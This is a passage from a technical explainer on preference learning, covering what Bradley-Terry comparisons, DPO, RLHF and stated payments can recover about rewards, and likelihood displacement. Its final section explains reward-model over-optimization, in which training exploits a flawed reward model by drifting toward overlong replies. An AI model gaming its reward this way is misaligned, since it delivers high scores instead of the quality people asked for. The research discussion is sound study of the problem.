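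**Optimal demonstrations** come from someone who takes only the best actions and, where several are equally good, takes each of them sometimes. They show which actions are best in each situation, but they fit any rewards that make those actions best. If the shop's employee always gives the return address and never adds a sales pitch, an observer learns that both choices are right, but not whether leaving out the address is a small flaw or makes the reply useless. The observer knows enough to copy the employee, but not to choose between two imperfect replies.

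**Noisy demonstrations** can reveal more. If the demonstrator makes worse mistakes less often, according to an exact exponential formula, the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. The demonstrations still leave two things about the reward undetermined. One is its timing, since a step could earn a bonus that the next step takes back. The other is how the reward is divided among the chance outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. Neither affects which policy is best in that environment. The second hardly matters for writing text, because adding a given token to a text has only one possible result.

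**Noisy comparisons**, in which the labeler follows the Bradley-Terry formula, can determine the reward of every step that can occur, with no unknown constant. This result holds when the labeler can compare any two fragments of behaviour, as Skalse and colleagues assume, including a single step with an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, which provides the reference point missing from the kettle example. When the labeler compares only complete runs, as people who judge finished answers do, the comparisons don't determine the constant or fully determine when the rewards arrive.

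**Error-free comparisons** reveal less. Doubling every reward leaves every verdict unchanged, so the unit is always unknown. How much else is unknown depends on the environment. In the worst case, the data reveal only the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero, so a gap of 1 can't be distinguished from a gap of 1,000. In the best case, only the unit is unknown, because returns are sums of step rewards, and comparing long fragments with short ones can show how many small gains outweigh a large one.

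### Why mistakes can carry information

It seems odd that a labeler who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. The explanation lies in repetition. Take two pairs of kettle drafts, one with a reward gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 3. A perfect labeler picks the better draft every time in both pairs, so the verdicts are identical. A Bradley-Terry labeler picks it 73% of the time in the first pair and 95% in the second. With enough repetitions, the shop can estimate the probability $p$ of a win and solve for the gap:

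$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The labeler's error rate depends on the size of the gap between the two answers. A single noisy verdict still carries less information than a single correct one, as the earlier calculation in bits showed. Noisy verdicts have the advantage only in the limit, when the labeler judges each pair enough times for the error rate to be measured.

Inferring the size of a reward gap from win rates also depends on using the right formula. If a labeler picks the worse draft 10% of the time however large the gap, the frequencies reveal only which draft is better. Even similar-looking formulas can give different sizes. If one pair has a win rate of 73% and another 99.9%, the logistic formula makes the second gap about seven times the first, while Gaussian noise with a fixed spread makes it about five times. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the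 precise structure of the noise and on unlimited data. It also assumes that the *rationality coefficient*, which measures how reliably choices follow true preferences, is known. Without it, the frequencies determine only the product of that coefficient and the reward.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, avoid assuming that any true score exists. In their analysis, the preference information in comparison data is the probability that one answer beats another, for each pair that occurs in the data. If no set of scores reproduces those probabilities, Bradley-Terry training with unlimited data converges on the closest set that the model can represent, and the pairs that occur most often count most. Even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the score measures quality. If a developer draws winners from one generator and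 losers independently from another, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the answer among winners and among losers. Such a score records how much more common an answer is among the winners. It needn't have anything to do with how much better the answer is.

Noisy demonstrations have the same weakness, because inferring how bad mistakes are from the demonstrations also requires a formula for how demonstrators make them. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. They study how much error in the model an inference can tolerate.

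### Choosing a model that can't be best at everything

For a single prompt, ranking the answers is enough to identify the best one. But training produces one model that has to answer every prompt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked whether comparisons between individual answers are enough to choose the best model. They consider a single developer's preferences, so the question doesn't involve disagreement between people.

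In one example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B is better on two other prompts, by 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall because its advantage is 100 units and model B's advantages total 0.4.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can always select the developer's most preferred model from those available. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. One model is better on the first prompt and the other on the second. Two developers agree on both verdicts, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. However many comparisons they collect, their datasets are identical, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one developer doesn't get the model they prefer.

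The theorem matters in practice because training rarely offers a model that is best on every prompt. If it did, the developer could just pick that model. All prompts share a limited number of parameters, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits how much can change. Improving the answer to one prompt may therefore make the answer to another worse, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the size of both changes. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by following 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. This is only indirect evidence of a trade-off, because a higher DPO loss on a pair doesn't prove that the model now writes a worse answer to that prompt.

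A model resembles a gamble to its developer, because users' prompts are unpredictable and the developer receives whatever the model's answers are worth. Whitfill and Slocum use this correspondence in their proofs, treating prompts as chance events. It also explains a related remark by Skalse and colleagues that error-free comparisons can be insufficient for finding the best policy when outcomes depend on chance, since knowing how the outcomes rank isn't enough to choose between gambles.

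Comparisons between gambles, however, can reveal how much better one answer is than another. Someone who prefers a 1% chance of correcting the medical error to a certain improvement in spelling must value the correction more than 100 times as much. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free preferences over such lotteries determine the returns of complete runs up to an additive constant and a choice of unit, a result that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. The limit therefore applies to comparisons of single answers, which developers normally collect.

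The theorem assumes error-free verdicts. When verdicts are noisy, the Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one reply is than another from how often labelers prefer it, but Whitfill and Slocum identify two problems with relying on this. First, preference datasets typically contain one verdict per pair, too few to show how often labelers prefer each reply. A reward model can also use verdicts on similar pairs, but its estimates then depend on which pairs it treats as similar. Second, a win rate can reflect how easily people see a difference rather than how much the difference matters. Labelers would almost always prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and they would almost always prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements similar importance.

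The theorem doesn't say how large the resulting loss will be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make a similar criticism of the Skalse framework, which counts a data source as insufficient even when the rewards in a group lead to almost equally good results. They propose measuring the damage by

$$\min_{z}\;\max_{R\in G}\;L(R,z)$$

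where $G$ is the group of rewards that fit the data, $z$ is the developer's choice, and $L(R,z)$ is the loss from that choice if $R$ is the true reward. Suppose A is better on one prompt and B on another, and each advantage could be worth anything from 0 to 100. Choosing either model risks a loss of 100. Picking one of them at random for each reply reduces the worst-case average loss to 50, and no other choice does better. If the developer also knew that A's advantage was at least 90 and B's at most 1, choosing A would carry no risk.

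### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers directly how much better one answer is than another. Their labelers chose the better of two answers, then stated the most they would pay to receive it instead of the worse one. Money has a meaningful scale, unlike a five-point rating, because an improvement worth five dollars should be worth as much as five improvements worth one dollar each. The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, on answers from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic preference dataset, and released them as CardinalPrefs. Some of the judgments measure value against a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Labelers reported anecdotally, without timing measurements, that stating a value made each example take roughly 6 to 10% longer.

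To train on these values, the researchers changed the DPO loss. Let $m$ be the stated payment for moving from the losing answer to the winning one. Their method, cardinal DPO or CDPO, minimises the average of

$$\big(\beta\,(g_w-g_l)-m\big)^2$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ have the same meaning as in the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO gives a spelling correction and a medical correction the same label. CDPO sets a larger target for the one with the larger payment.

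On held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error in predicting the stated payments was 56% lower than DPO's, so the payments are not pure noise. The test favours CDPO, though, because the researchers trained it to predict payments and trained DPO to predict only the order.

A small experiment on choosing between models provides stronger evidence. Labelers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. CDPO favoured the model that the labeler preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO matched the labeler's preference 92% of the time and DPO 33%. The stated payments therefore helped predict a judgment that labelers made separately. But the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the results may exaggerate CDPO's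 advantage.

In a simulation, a reward model supplied exact gaps for CDPO and only their signs for DPO. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows what sizes are worth when they contain no human error. With the real payments, the gains for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were smaller:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
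|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, CDPO gets about as many pairs right as DPO, but does better on the important ones and worse on style. The evidence is thin, though. Most of the accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for them. The results also changed greatly with $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly. On Arena-Hard, the relative gain of 55% is an absolute gain of only 2.1 points.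 On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods differed by less than half a point.

### Does stated payment measure value?

Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising a reward fitted to payments selects the best available model, given enough data to cover every prompt and every pair of answers. The proof assumes that each payment equals the true difference in value, and there are several reasons to doubt that assumption.

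The payments were hypothetical, but the researchers cite a review of earlier studies to support their view that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. If people overstate every payment by the same factor, the choice of model stays the same, because all rewards are multiplied by a constant. Uneven overstatement is a problem because labelers might, for instance, name very large sums for anything that sounds medical, which would distort trade-offs between medical prompts and others.

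The method also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how much they are already spending. This is reasonable for small improvements but less so for a dangerous error, where a labeler's budget may keep the amount they offer well below the value of avoiding harm. It is also unclear whose value the labeler reports. The theorem concerns the developer's preferences, and the medical advice affects a patient, but the payment comes from a hired labeler who is neither the developer nor the patient.

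Payments are also hard to combine across labelers. To make their scales comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation. If one labeler received more of the high-stakes prompts, this step would shrink real differences. The project had five labelers, and no two judged the same training example. On a small separate set, agreement between labelers was about 67%. Stated payments supply information that verdicts lack, but using them replaces some of the reliance on a noise formula with reliance on assumptions about what a dollar means to each labeler.

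### When people disagree

Comparison datasets usually mix verdicts from many people. If they want different things, a single reward model describes an average customer who may not exist. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. They define the *distortion* of a training method as the worst-case value, over all possible populations, of

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best available policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method selects}}$$

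Utility is the value that one person places on an answer, here between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

Suppose the shop's customers disagree about the free postage label. For 18.7% of them, a reply with the label has a utility of 1 and a reply without it has a utility of 0. The other 81.3% slightly prefer the reply without the label, which has a utility of 0.1 for them, while the reply with it has a utility of 0. Suppose also that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the rationality coefficient set so that a person picks a reply with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons. The minority then chooses the label 99% of the time and the majority 39% of the time, so the reply with the label wins about half of all comparisons. A population that didn't care about the label would produce the same tie, but in this one the average utility is 0.187 with the label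 and 0.081 without it.

The verdicts underweight strong preferences because the logistic curve flattens out. A gap of 0.1 moves the majority's choices 11 percentage points away from an even split, but a gap ten times as large moves the minority's by only 49. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this failure can occur with only two answers, and that it arises for any formula in which the chance of a win isn't proportional to the gap.

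Gölz and colleagues use the same construction with a large number of answers, only one of which appeals to the minority. Every pair is tied, so a method can do no better than guess and will almost always miss the best answer. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the rationality coefficient. With the 1% error rate, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, so the best policy may offer 2.34 times the average utility of the one selected. The limit approaches 1 as choices become nearly random, and it grows without bound as they become perfectly reliable. As with a single labeler, unlimited error-free verdicts conceal how strongly people feel.

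The loss stays bounded only if everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a known limit on their reliability. The loss also depends on the training method. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee of 2.34 in this example. It uses no reward model and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy allowed by the penalty.

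RLHF has a weaker guarantee, and DPO is equivalent to it in this analysis. With no penalty for leaving the starting policy, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the limit, about 5.5 here. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, one popular answer appears in nearly all comparisons, but the starting policy almost never writes it. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons well and ranks two other answers in the wrong order. The penalty then keeps the policy from moving to the popular answer, which leaves it with the two answers ranked in the wrong order. If the developer selects the two answers in each pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, there may be no bound. These are worst cases, and the exponential one depends on a mismatch between the compared answers and the starting policy. Gölz and colleagues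 leave open how badly RLHF can do when the starting policy supplies the pairs, which is closer to normal practice.

Reference answers would only partly solve the shop's problem. If every customer wrote the reply they wanted, 18.7% of the replies would include the label. The shop would then know the size of the minority, which it can't learn from the pooled verdicts, but not how much more the minority cares than the majority.

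Several verdicts from the same person are more informative than additional anonymous verdicts. If one person judged each pair many times and followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the shop could recover that person's utilities up to a constant. The shop may need less data per person to learn the mix of preferences in a population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise preferences can't identify this mix, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions on how preferences vary. Both kinds of data link several choices to one person, so the shop can see which preferences go together. The InstructGPT rankings provided such links, but the standard reward-model loss splits each ranking into pairs and doesn't use the ranker's identity.

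## When can comparisons recover the detail in a reference answer?

Comparisons can establish whether the shop wants the free postage label, but they may not reveal how much it cares about the label, no matter how many are collected. As the count in bits showed, error-free verdicts on five pairs that each differ in one feature are enough to recover the whole target, but someone has to know which features to vary to build those pairs. Developers usually don't, so they sample drafts from a model and use whatever differences the drafts happen to have.

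### What has to go right

Comparisons can recover a detail only if at least one candidate includes it. If every draft omits the free label, the shop collects the same verdicts whether it wants the label or not. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the equivalent result for a single DPO update. The update changes an answer's log-probability roughly in proportion to the gap between how often the answer wins and how often the current policy implies it should. An answer that never appears in the data has no wins or losses, so in this analysis the update leaves its log-probability unchanged.

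Pairs must also differ in the detail without differing in everything else. Suppose 1% of drafts include the label, while each of the other four features appears independently in half of them. Two random drafts differ on the label in about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99). The drafts agree on the other four features in only one of every sixteen such pairs, so about one random pair in 800 isolates the label. In the rest of the pairs that differ on the label, other differences can also affect the choice. If the shop wants the label, and a faultless labeler counts matching features and picks at random when the counts are equal, the draft with the label wins about 75% of the pairs that differ on it. A learner that looks only at the label therefore learns no more from this labeler than from one who judges only the label and errs a quarter of the time.

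The labeler also has to notice the difference. A missing sentence about postage is easy to overlook in a long reply, and a wrong digit in a postcode is even easier to miss. Suppose two drafts differ only in the label, and the labeler spots this one time in five and otherwise picks at random. The better draft then wins 60% of the time, and each verdict provides about 0.03 bits of information. The shop needs at least 34 such verdicts to learn as much as it would from one verdict by a labeler who noticed the difference.

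Comparisons can recover the detail only if there are enough of them. In a thousand random pairs, about 20 differ on the label, and a majority vote among those 20 gives the right answer roughly 99% of the time. The shop has then used a thousand comparisons to learn one bit, and it still has to know to look at the label. Real replies differ in many ways. If 1,000 irrelevant details vary as rarely as the label does, about 20 of them will appear in the winning draft in at least 15 of their 20 pairs by chance, which is as good a record as the label's.

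Finally, the model must be able to produce the detail, which was the obstacle with the return address. Even if a reward model has learned from an employee's drafts that mentioning the free label deserves a high reward, a policy that mentions it once in 100,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of mentioning it in 10,000 episodes. Preference training without prior SFT often fails for a similar reason.

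### Coverage

*Coverage* is the extent to which the candidates compared include the kinds of answer one needs to learn about. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, put a number on it and prove that DPO needs more of it than reinforcement learning does. They assume that the starting policy writes the candidates, and they look for a limit $C$ on how much more often another policy $\pi$ could write any given answer:

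$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Global coverage requires a single finite $C$ that holds for every possible policy. Partial coverage requires $C$ to hold only for policies within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of the starting policy, so its constant is never larger and can be much smaller.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on answers from the starting policy. Under global coverage, the DPO policy scores at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ below the best policy on the penalised objective. Reinforcement learning has a guarantee of the same form with the smaller constant if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits, which developers commonly enforce by clipping or rescaling.

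DPO and reinforcement learning differ in where they apply the penalty for leaving the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy writes drafts A and B half the time each and never writes draft C, and the ideal trained policy would write A 73% of the time and B 27%. A policy that writes A 69.4% of the time, B 25.7% and C about 5% has the same DPO loss as the ideal policy, even if C insults the customer, because the loss depends only on the ratio between A and B. Reinforcement learning draws its samples from the policy in training, so it would sample C, and the penalty for a text that the starting policy never writes is infinite. Song and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, without global coverage, DPO can fit the observed rewards closely and still perform arbitrarily badly.

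A real language model gives every text some probability, so $C$ is finite. But for any given answer, there is a policy that always writes it, so $C$ must be at least one divided by the probability of the rarest answer. The 200-bit kettle reply alone puts $C$ above $10^{60}$. No dataset of ordinary text therefore has useful global coverage when coverage is measured answer by answer. The guarantee for reinforcement learning may also be weak, since Song and colleagues acknowledge that the partial constant can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence.

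Comparisons work in practice because answers share features. Suppose the return address adds one point to a reply's value to the shop and the sales pitch subtracts one. The labeler sees drafts with both, drafts with neither and drafts with only the pitch. Drafts with both beat drafts with only the pitch, so the address is good. Drafts with neither also beat drafts with only the pitch, so the pitch is bad. A model that scores replies by adding up their features can then rank a reply with the address and no pitch highest, although nobody has compared such a reply with anything.

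Song and colleagues observed this in a simulation with 100 possible answers, each described by 16 numbers. They generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the answers, excluding the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best answer while lowering the probability of the winners in the data. In a second simulation, 500 answers had no features in common, so the comparisons gave no information about the quality of answers outside the data. DPO still raised the average probability of those answers.

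They also tested the theory on language models with HyPO, a method that keeps the DPO loss but, as in reinforcement learning, computes the penalty on fresh samples from the policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the divergence from the starting policy from 69 to 49. It still did worse than full reinforcement learning with PPO, so the penalty can't account for the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

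### Choosing which answers to compare

If comparisons recover detail mainly through features that answers share, pairs that differ in only a few of those features should help. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, get such pairs by letting answers branch like a tree. The model writes an opening, continues it in more than one way, then does the same with each continuation. Many of the finished answers share an opening, and the labeler judges only the text after they diverge.

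The researchers compared this method with the usual one, in which the model writes each answer separately. They built about 20,000 pairs of each kind for chat, school mathematics and dialogue summaries, had GPT-4 label them, trained a reward model on each set and ran PPO against it. Policies trained with the branching pairs beat those trained with the usual pairs 74% of the time in chat, 63% in mathematics and 58% in summarisation, or 65% on average. The labeler also had about a fifth less text to judge, because it could skip the opening that both answers share. But GPT-4 also compared the policies' answers, so part of the gain may come from a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences.

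Qiu and colleagues expect branching to help only under some conditions. Their theory treats a reward model as a network that links answers if the pretrained model already treats them as similar or a labeler has compared them. Estimating how two distant answers rank requires following a path of links, and each link adds uncertainty. Branching pairs do better than independent pairs when the task is very diverse and the links between similar answers are unreliable. When those links are almost certain, independent pairs do better on diverse tasks, and the two kinds perform about equally on simpler tasks.

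A developer can also ask the labeler why they chose one answer over the other. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* illustrates this with a person foraging for mushrooms. Someone who explains a choice by colour and shape also implies that weight doesn't matter, so one explanation can show whether each of several features matters. The shop could learn about the free label from a single badly confounded pair if the labeler gave it as the reason.

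### What the model already knows

People often guess the reason for a choice without asking. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would assume the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, and nobody would assume the student chose Brown because its name comes early in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model initially treats both kinds of explanation as equally plausible if its input includes features for both.

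A pretrained language model has learned enough about people from its training text to make the same guess, so it can need fewer verdicts. Suppose a labeler errs a quarter of the time, so each verdict multiplies the odds in favour of the winning option by three. Starting from even odds, a learner needs a lead of three verdicts, meaning three more for the label than against it, to reach a 96% probability that the shop wants it. If the learner starts at nine to one in favour, because customers generally like free returns, it needs a lead of one. When the shop is unusual, the same knowledge can increase the number of verdicts needed, and a learner that starts at nine to one against the truth needs a lead of five.

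Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each study making 20 choices each. They represented each option as 4,096 numbers, so infinitely many combinations of weights could fit one person's choices perfectly. They asked a language model to list reasons for picking either option in sample pairs and to condense those reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films. They located these dimensions within the 4,096-number representation and fitted each person's preferences using only those ten.

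Among the roughly 150 people in each study who gave no further feedback, this predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline. A stronger one is the set of ten directions along which the options vary most, which can be found without knowing anything about people. The language model's dimensions predicted choices better than this baseline for dilemmas, but only equally well for films. The researchers never tested prediction for chatbot answers, where 15 dimensions covered just 6% of the variation, compared with 15 to 17% in the other domains. Chatbot answers may differ in too many ways for a short list of dimensions to capture.

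Some participants also saw the system's guesses about their tastes after each choice and could remove the wrong ones. This raised accuracy by 4.5 points on dilemmas but had no measurable effect on films, where participants still preferred the profiles built with their corrections. A description of someone's preferences can therefore seem right to that person without predicting what they will choose.

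### Reading principles back out of verdicts

If verdicts contain the details that a labeler cares about, it should be possible to write those details down. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to do this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, or constitution. Their method starts with existing verdicts and looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce them.

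A language model proposes principles that might explain the verdict on each pair. The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often each principle agrees with the labeler. The principles with the best record form the constitution. When the researchers skipped this testing and picked principles at random, agreement on one synthetic dataset fell from 87% to 52%, which is about chance.

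That dataset came from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, with ten pairs for each rule. The recovered constitutions were often close to the original wording. Agreement was 92% on a second dataset, built from rules that most people would endorse, and 84% when the researchers reversed its verdicts. So 30 pairs can be enough to recover three simple rules, including rules that go against the model's leanings. But each pair was written to illustrate one of the rules, so this is close to the ideal case of five kettle pairs.

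Human verdicts are a harder case. On AlpacaEval, a collection of human judgments about chatbot answers, GPT-4o agreed with most verdicts before it saw any constitution, so high agreement with one would prove little. The researchers reversed the verdicts to get a better test. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed verdicts without a constitution, and with 66% of those on unseen pairs when given a constitution drawn from 65 training pairs. In a larger test with 324 training pairs, agreement rose from 34% to 61%. The constitutions clearly carry some information, but not much, because simply reversing GPT-4o's unaided verdicts would have matched about 73% in the smaller test and 66% in the larger one.

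A constitution can also reproduce verdicts without giving the reasons for them. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that none of them shows what the labelers were thinking. In half of the runs on the original AlpacaEval verdicts, the constitution included a rule favouring wordy or redundant answers. Labelers probably didn't mean to reward redundancy, but length goes together with other things they liked, or with a bias they weren't aware of.

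The method would miss the free postage label. To avoid rules that don't generalise, it discards by default any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs, and only 2% of random kettle pairs differ on the label.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the answers instead. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into separate features that people can often interpret. This lets them distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, given how its candidate answers differ, from the preferences labelers express. Across seven datasets, they find that a small number of interpretable features account for most of the preference signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported that five to ten features account for much of the signal in six datasets. One such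 feature is the use of several paragraphs with headers.

A few general features can't capture the details of thousands of reference answers. Those details are either in the part of the signal that the features don't explain or absent from the verdicts.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

So far, the difficulty has been to get a detail into the verdicts. DPO can also lose a detail that the winning answer plainly contains, because its loss constrains only the difference between two log-probabilities. At the start of training, that difference hasn't changed, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose training then lowers the log-probability of the winning answer by 10 and that of the losing answer by 30. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss becomes

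$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times(-10+30)\big)=-\log\sigma(2)\approx 0.13$$

Training has gone well by this measure, even though the winning answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before ($e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$). That answer could be the employee's reply with the correct return address.

Lowering the rejected answer's probability is an easier way to reduce the loss than raising the preferred answer's. Cutting the former from 1% to 0.1% widens the gap between their log-probabilities exactly as much as raising the latter from 1% to 10%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the logarithm has no lower limit, so pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero can make the loss small whatever happens to the preferred answer. If the preferred answer doesn't gain the lost probability, answers outside the pair must, and the comparisons don't specify which ones. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*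 (2026), both answers became less likely during training on an Anthropic preference dataset, while probability became concentrated on outputs that the model already favoured.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the effect likelihood displacement and show that it can reverse the meaning of a preference. They trained small models on a statement with a single pair of one-word responses. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to as little as 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

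Their explanation is based on the vectors that represent words in a model. Training moves the model's internal state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's, which raises the score of any word whose vector points that way. In a toy version, the first number measures how affirmative a word is and the second how emphatic, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is (0.2, −1). If only the internal state moves, each word's score changes by the inner product of its vector with that direction: −0.2 for "No", −1.24 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". "No" has gained relative to "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" has gained relative to both. The subtraction cancels the negative meaning that the two answers share and leaves a difference in emphasis that happens to point slightly towards "Yes".

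The same thing happened with full answers. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model and preferred refusals to compliance. In over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model chose the better one. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

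To find the pairs responsible, they derived a score for how similar two answers look to the model:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors at each position in the winning and losing answers, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. A high score predicts a large drop in the winner's probability. On two public datasets, pairs with the highest scores caused severe drops, while pairs with the lowest scores made the winners more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

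This complicates the advice to use pairs that differ in one detail. Suppose two kettle drafts are identical except that one has an extra final sentence. Because internal vectors at different positions nearly always have positive inner products, the score is normally negative if the extra sentence is the free-label offer and the longer draft wins, and positive if it is the unwanted sales pitch and the shorter draft wins. Minimal pairs may therefore be a safer way to train a model with DPO to include a detail than to omit one. This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that branching pairs are useful, because they trained a reward model, which can score two similar answers without lowering the probability of either.

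Won and colleagues write that developers disagree on the same point. Some look for strong contrasts between winner and loser, and others for minimal differences. Won and colleagues think neither approach is right in itself, because the best losers depend on the target policy. They also offer a less alarming explanation for falling likelihood. Some preferences are met by concentrating probability on a few answers, and others by spreading it over many. In the second case, each winner in the dataset may lose probability to other answers that are just as good. They find this pattern in general instruction-following, where a request has many suitable replies.

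The explanation fits the wording of the kettle reply, which could vary in many ways, but it doesn't fit the address in the reply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance on mathematics and reasoning, and attributes this to the small number of correct responses.

One remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which prevented the fall in refusals in experiments by Razin and colleagues. They raised the refusal rate further by discarding 95% of the pairs and keeping only those with the lowest length-adjusted scores, but the benefit disappeared when they kept more than about 15%.

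Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. They show that the DPO loss fits two problems equally well: one that penalises changes to the probability of every possible answer, as the developer intended, and one that penalises changes only for answers in the dataset. In the second problem, if an answer outside the dataset has a higher reward than those in it, the best policy cuts every answer in the dataset to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its starting probability.

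Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is smallest when an answer's probability hasn't changed. In effect, it replaces the fixed $\beta$ with

$$\beta_i=\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}$$

so an answer that has become ten times less likely has a coefficient ten times as large, which is meant to pull it back. In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, 99.6% of the winners that lost probability in the first pass of DPO went on losing it in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, 4.2% did. Winners still became less likely on the whole, but by much less. The proof shows only that a penalty of this kind is necessary to prevent displacement, not that it is sufficient.

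### Training past what the comparisons settled

A learner can keep improving its fit to a set of preference judgments after it has learned everything useful in them. The result is *reward-model over-optimization*, in which the score that training maximises keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

Suppose the kettle drafts ran from 50 to 150 words, and the longer ones tended to win because they covered more of what the shop wanted. A reward model that rewards length may then fit the verdicts nearly as well as one that rewards the right features. The two models score most drafts in the dataset similarly, but they give different scores to a 900-word reply, which no labeler has seen. Reinforcement learning favors high-scoring replies, so it moves towards those on which the mistaken model is most wrong. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy slows this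 down. More verdicts on drafts like the original ones would do little to correct the error, but a few on the new, overlong replies would expose it.

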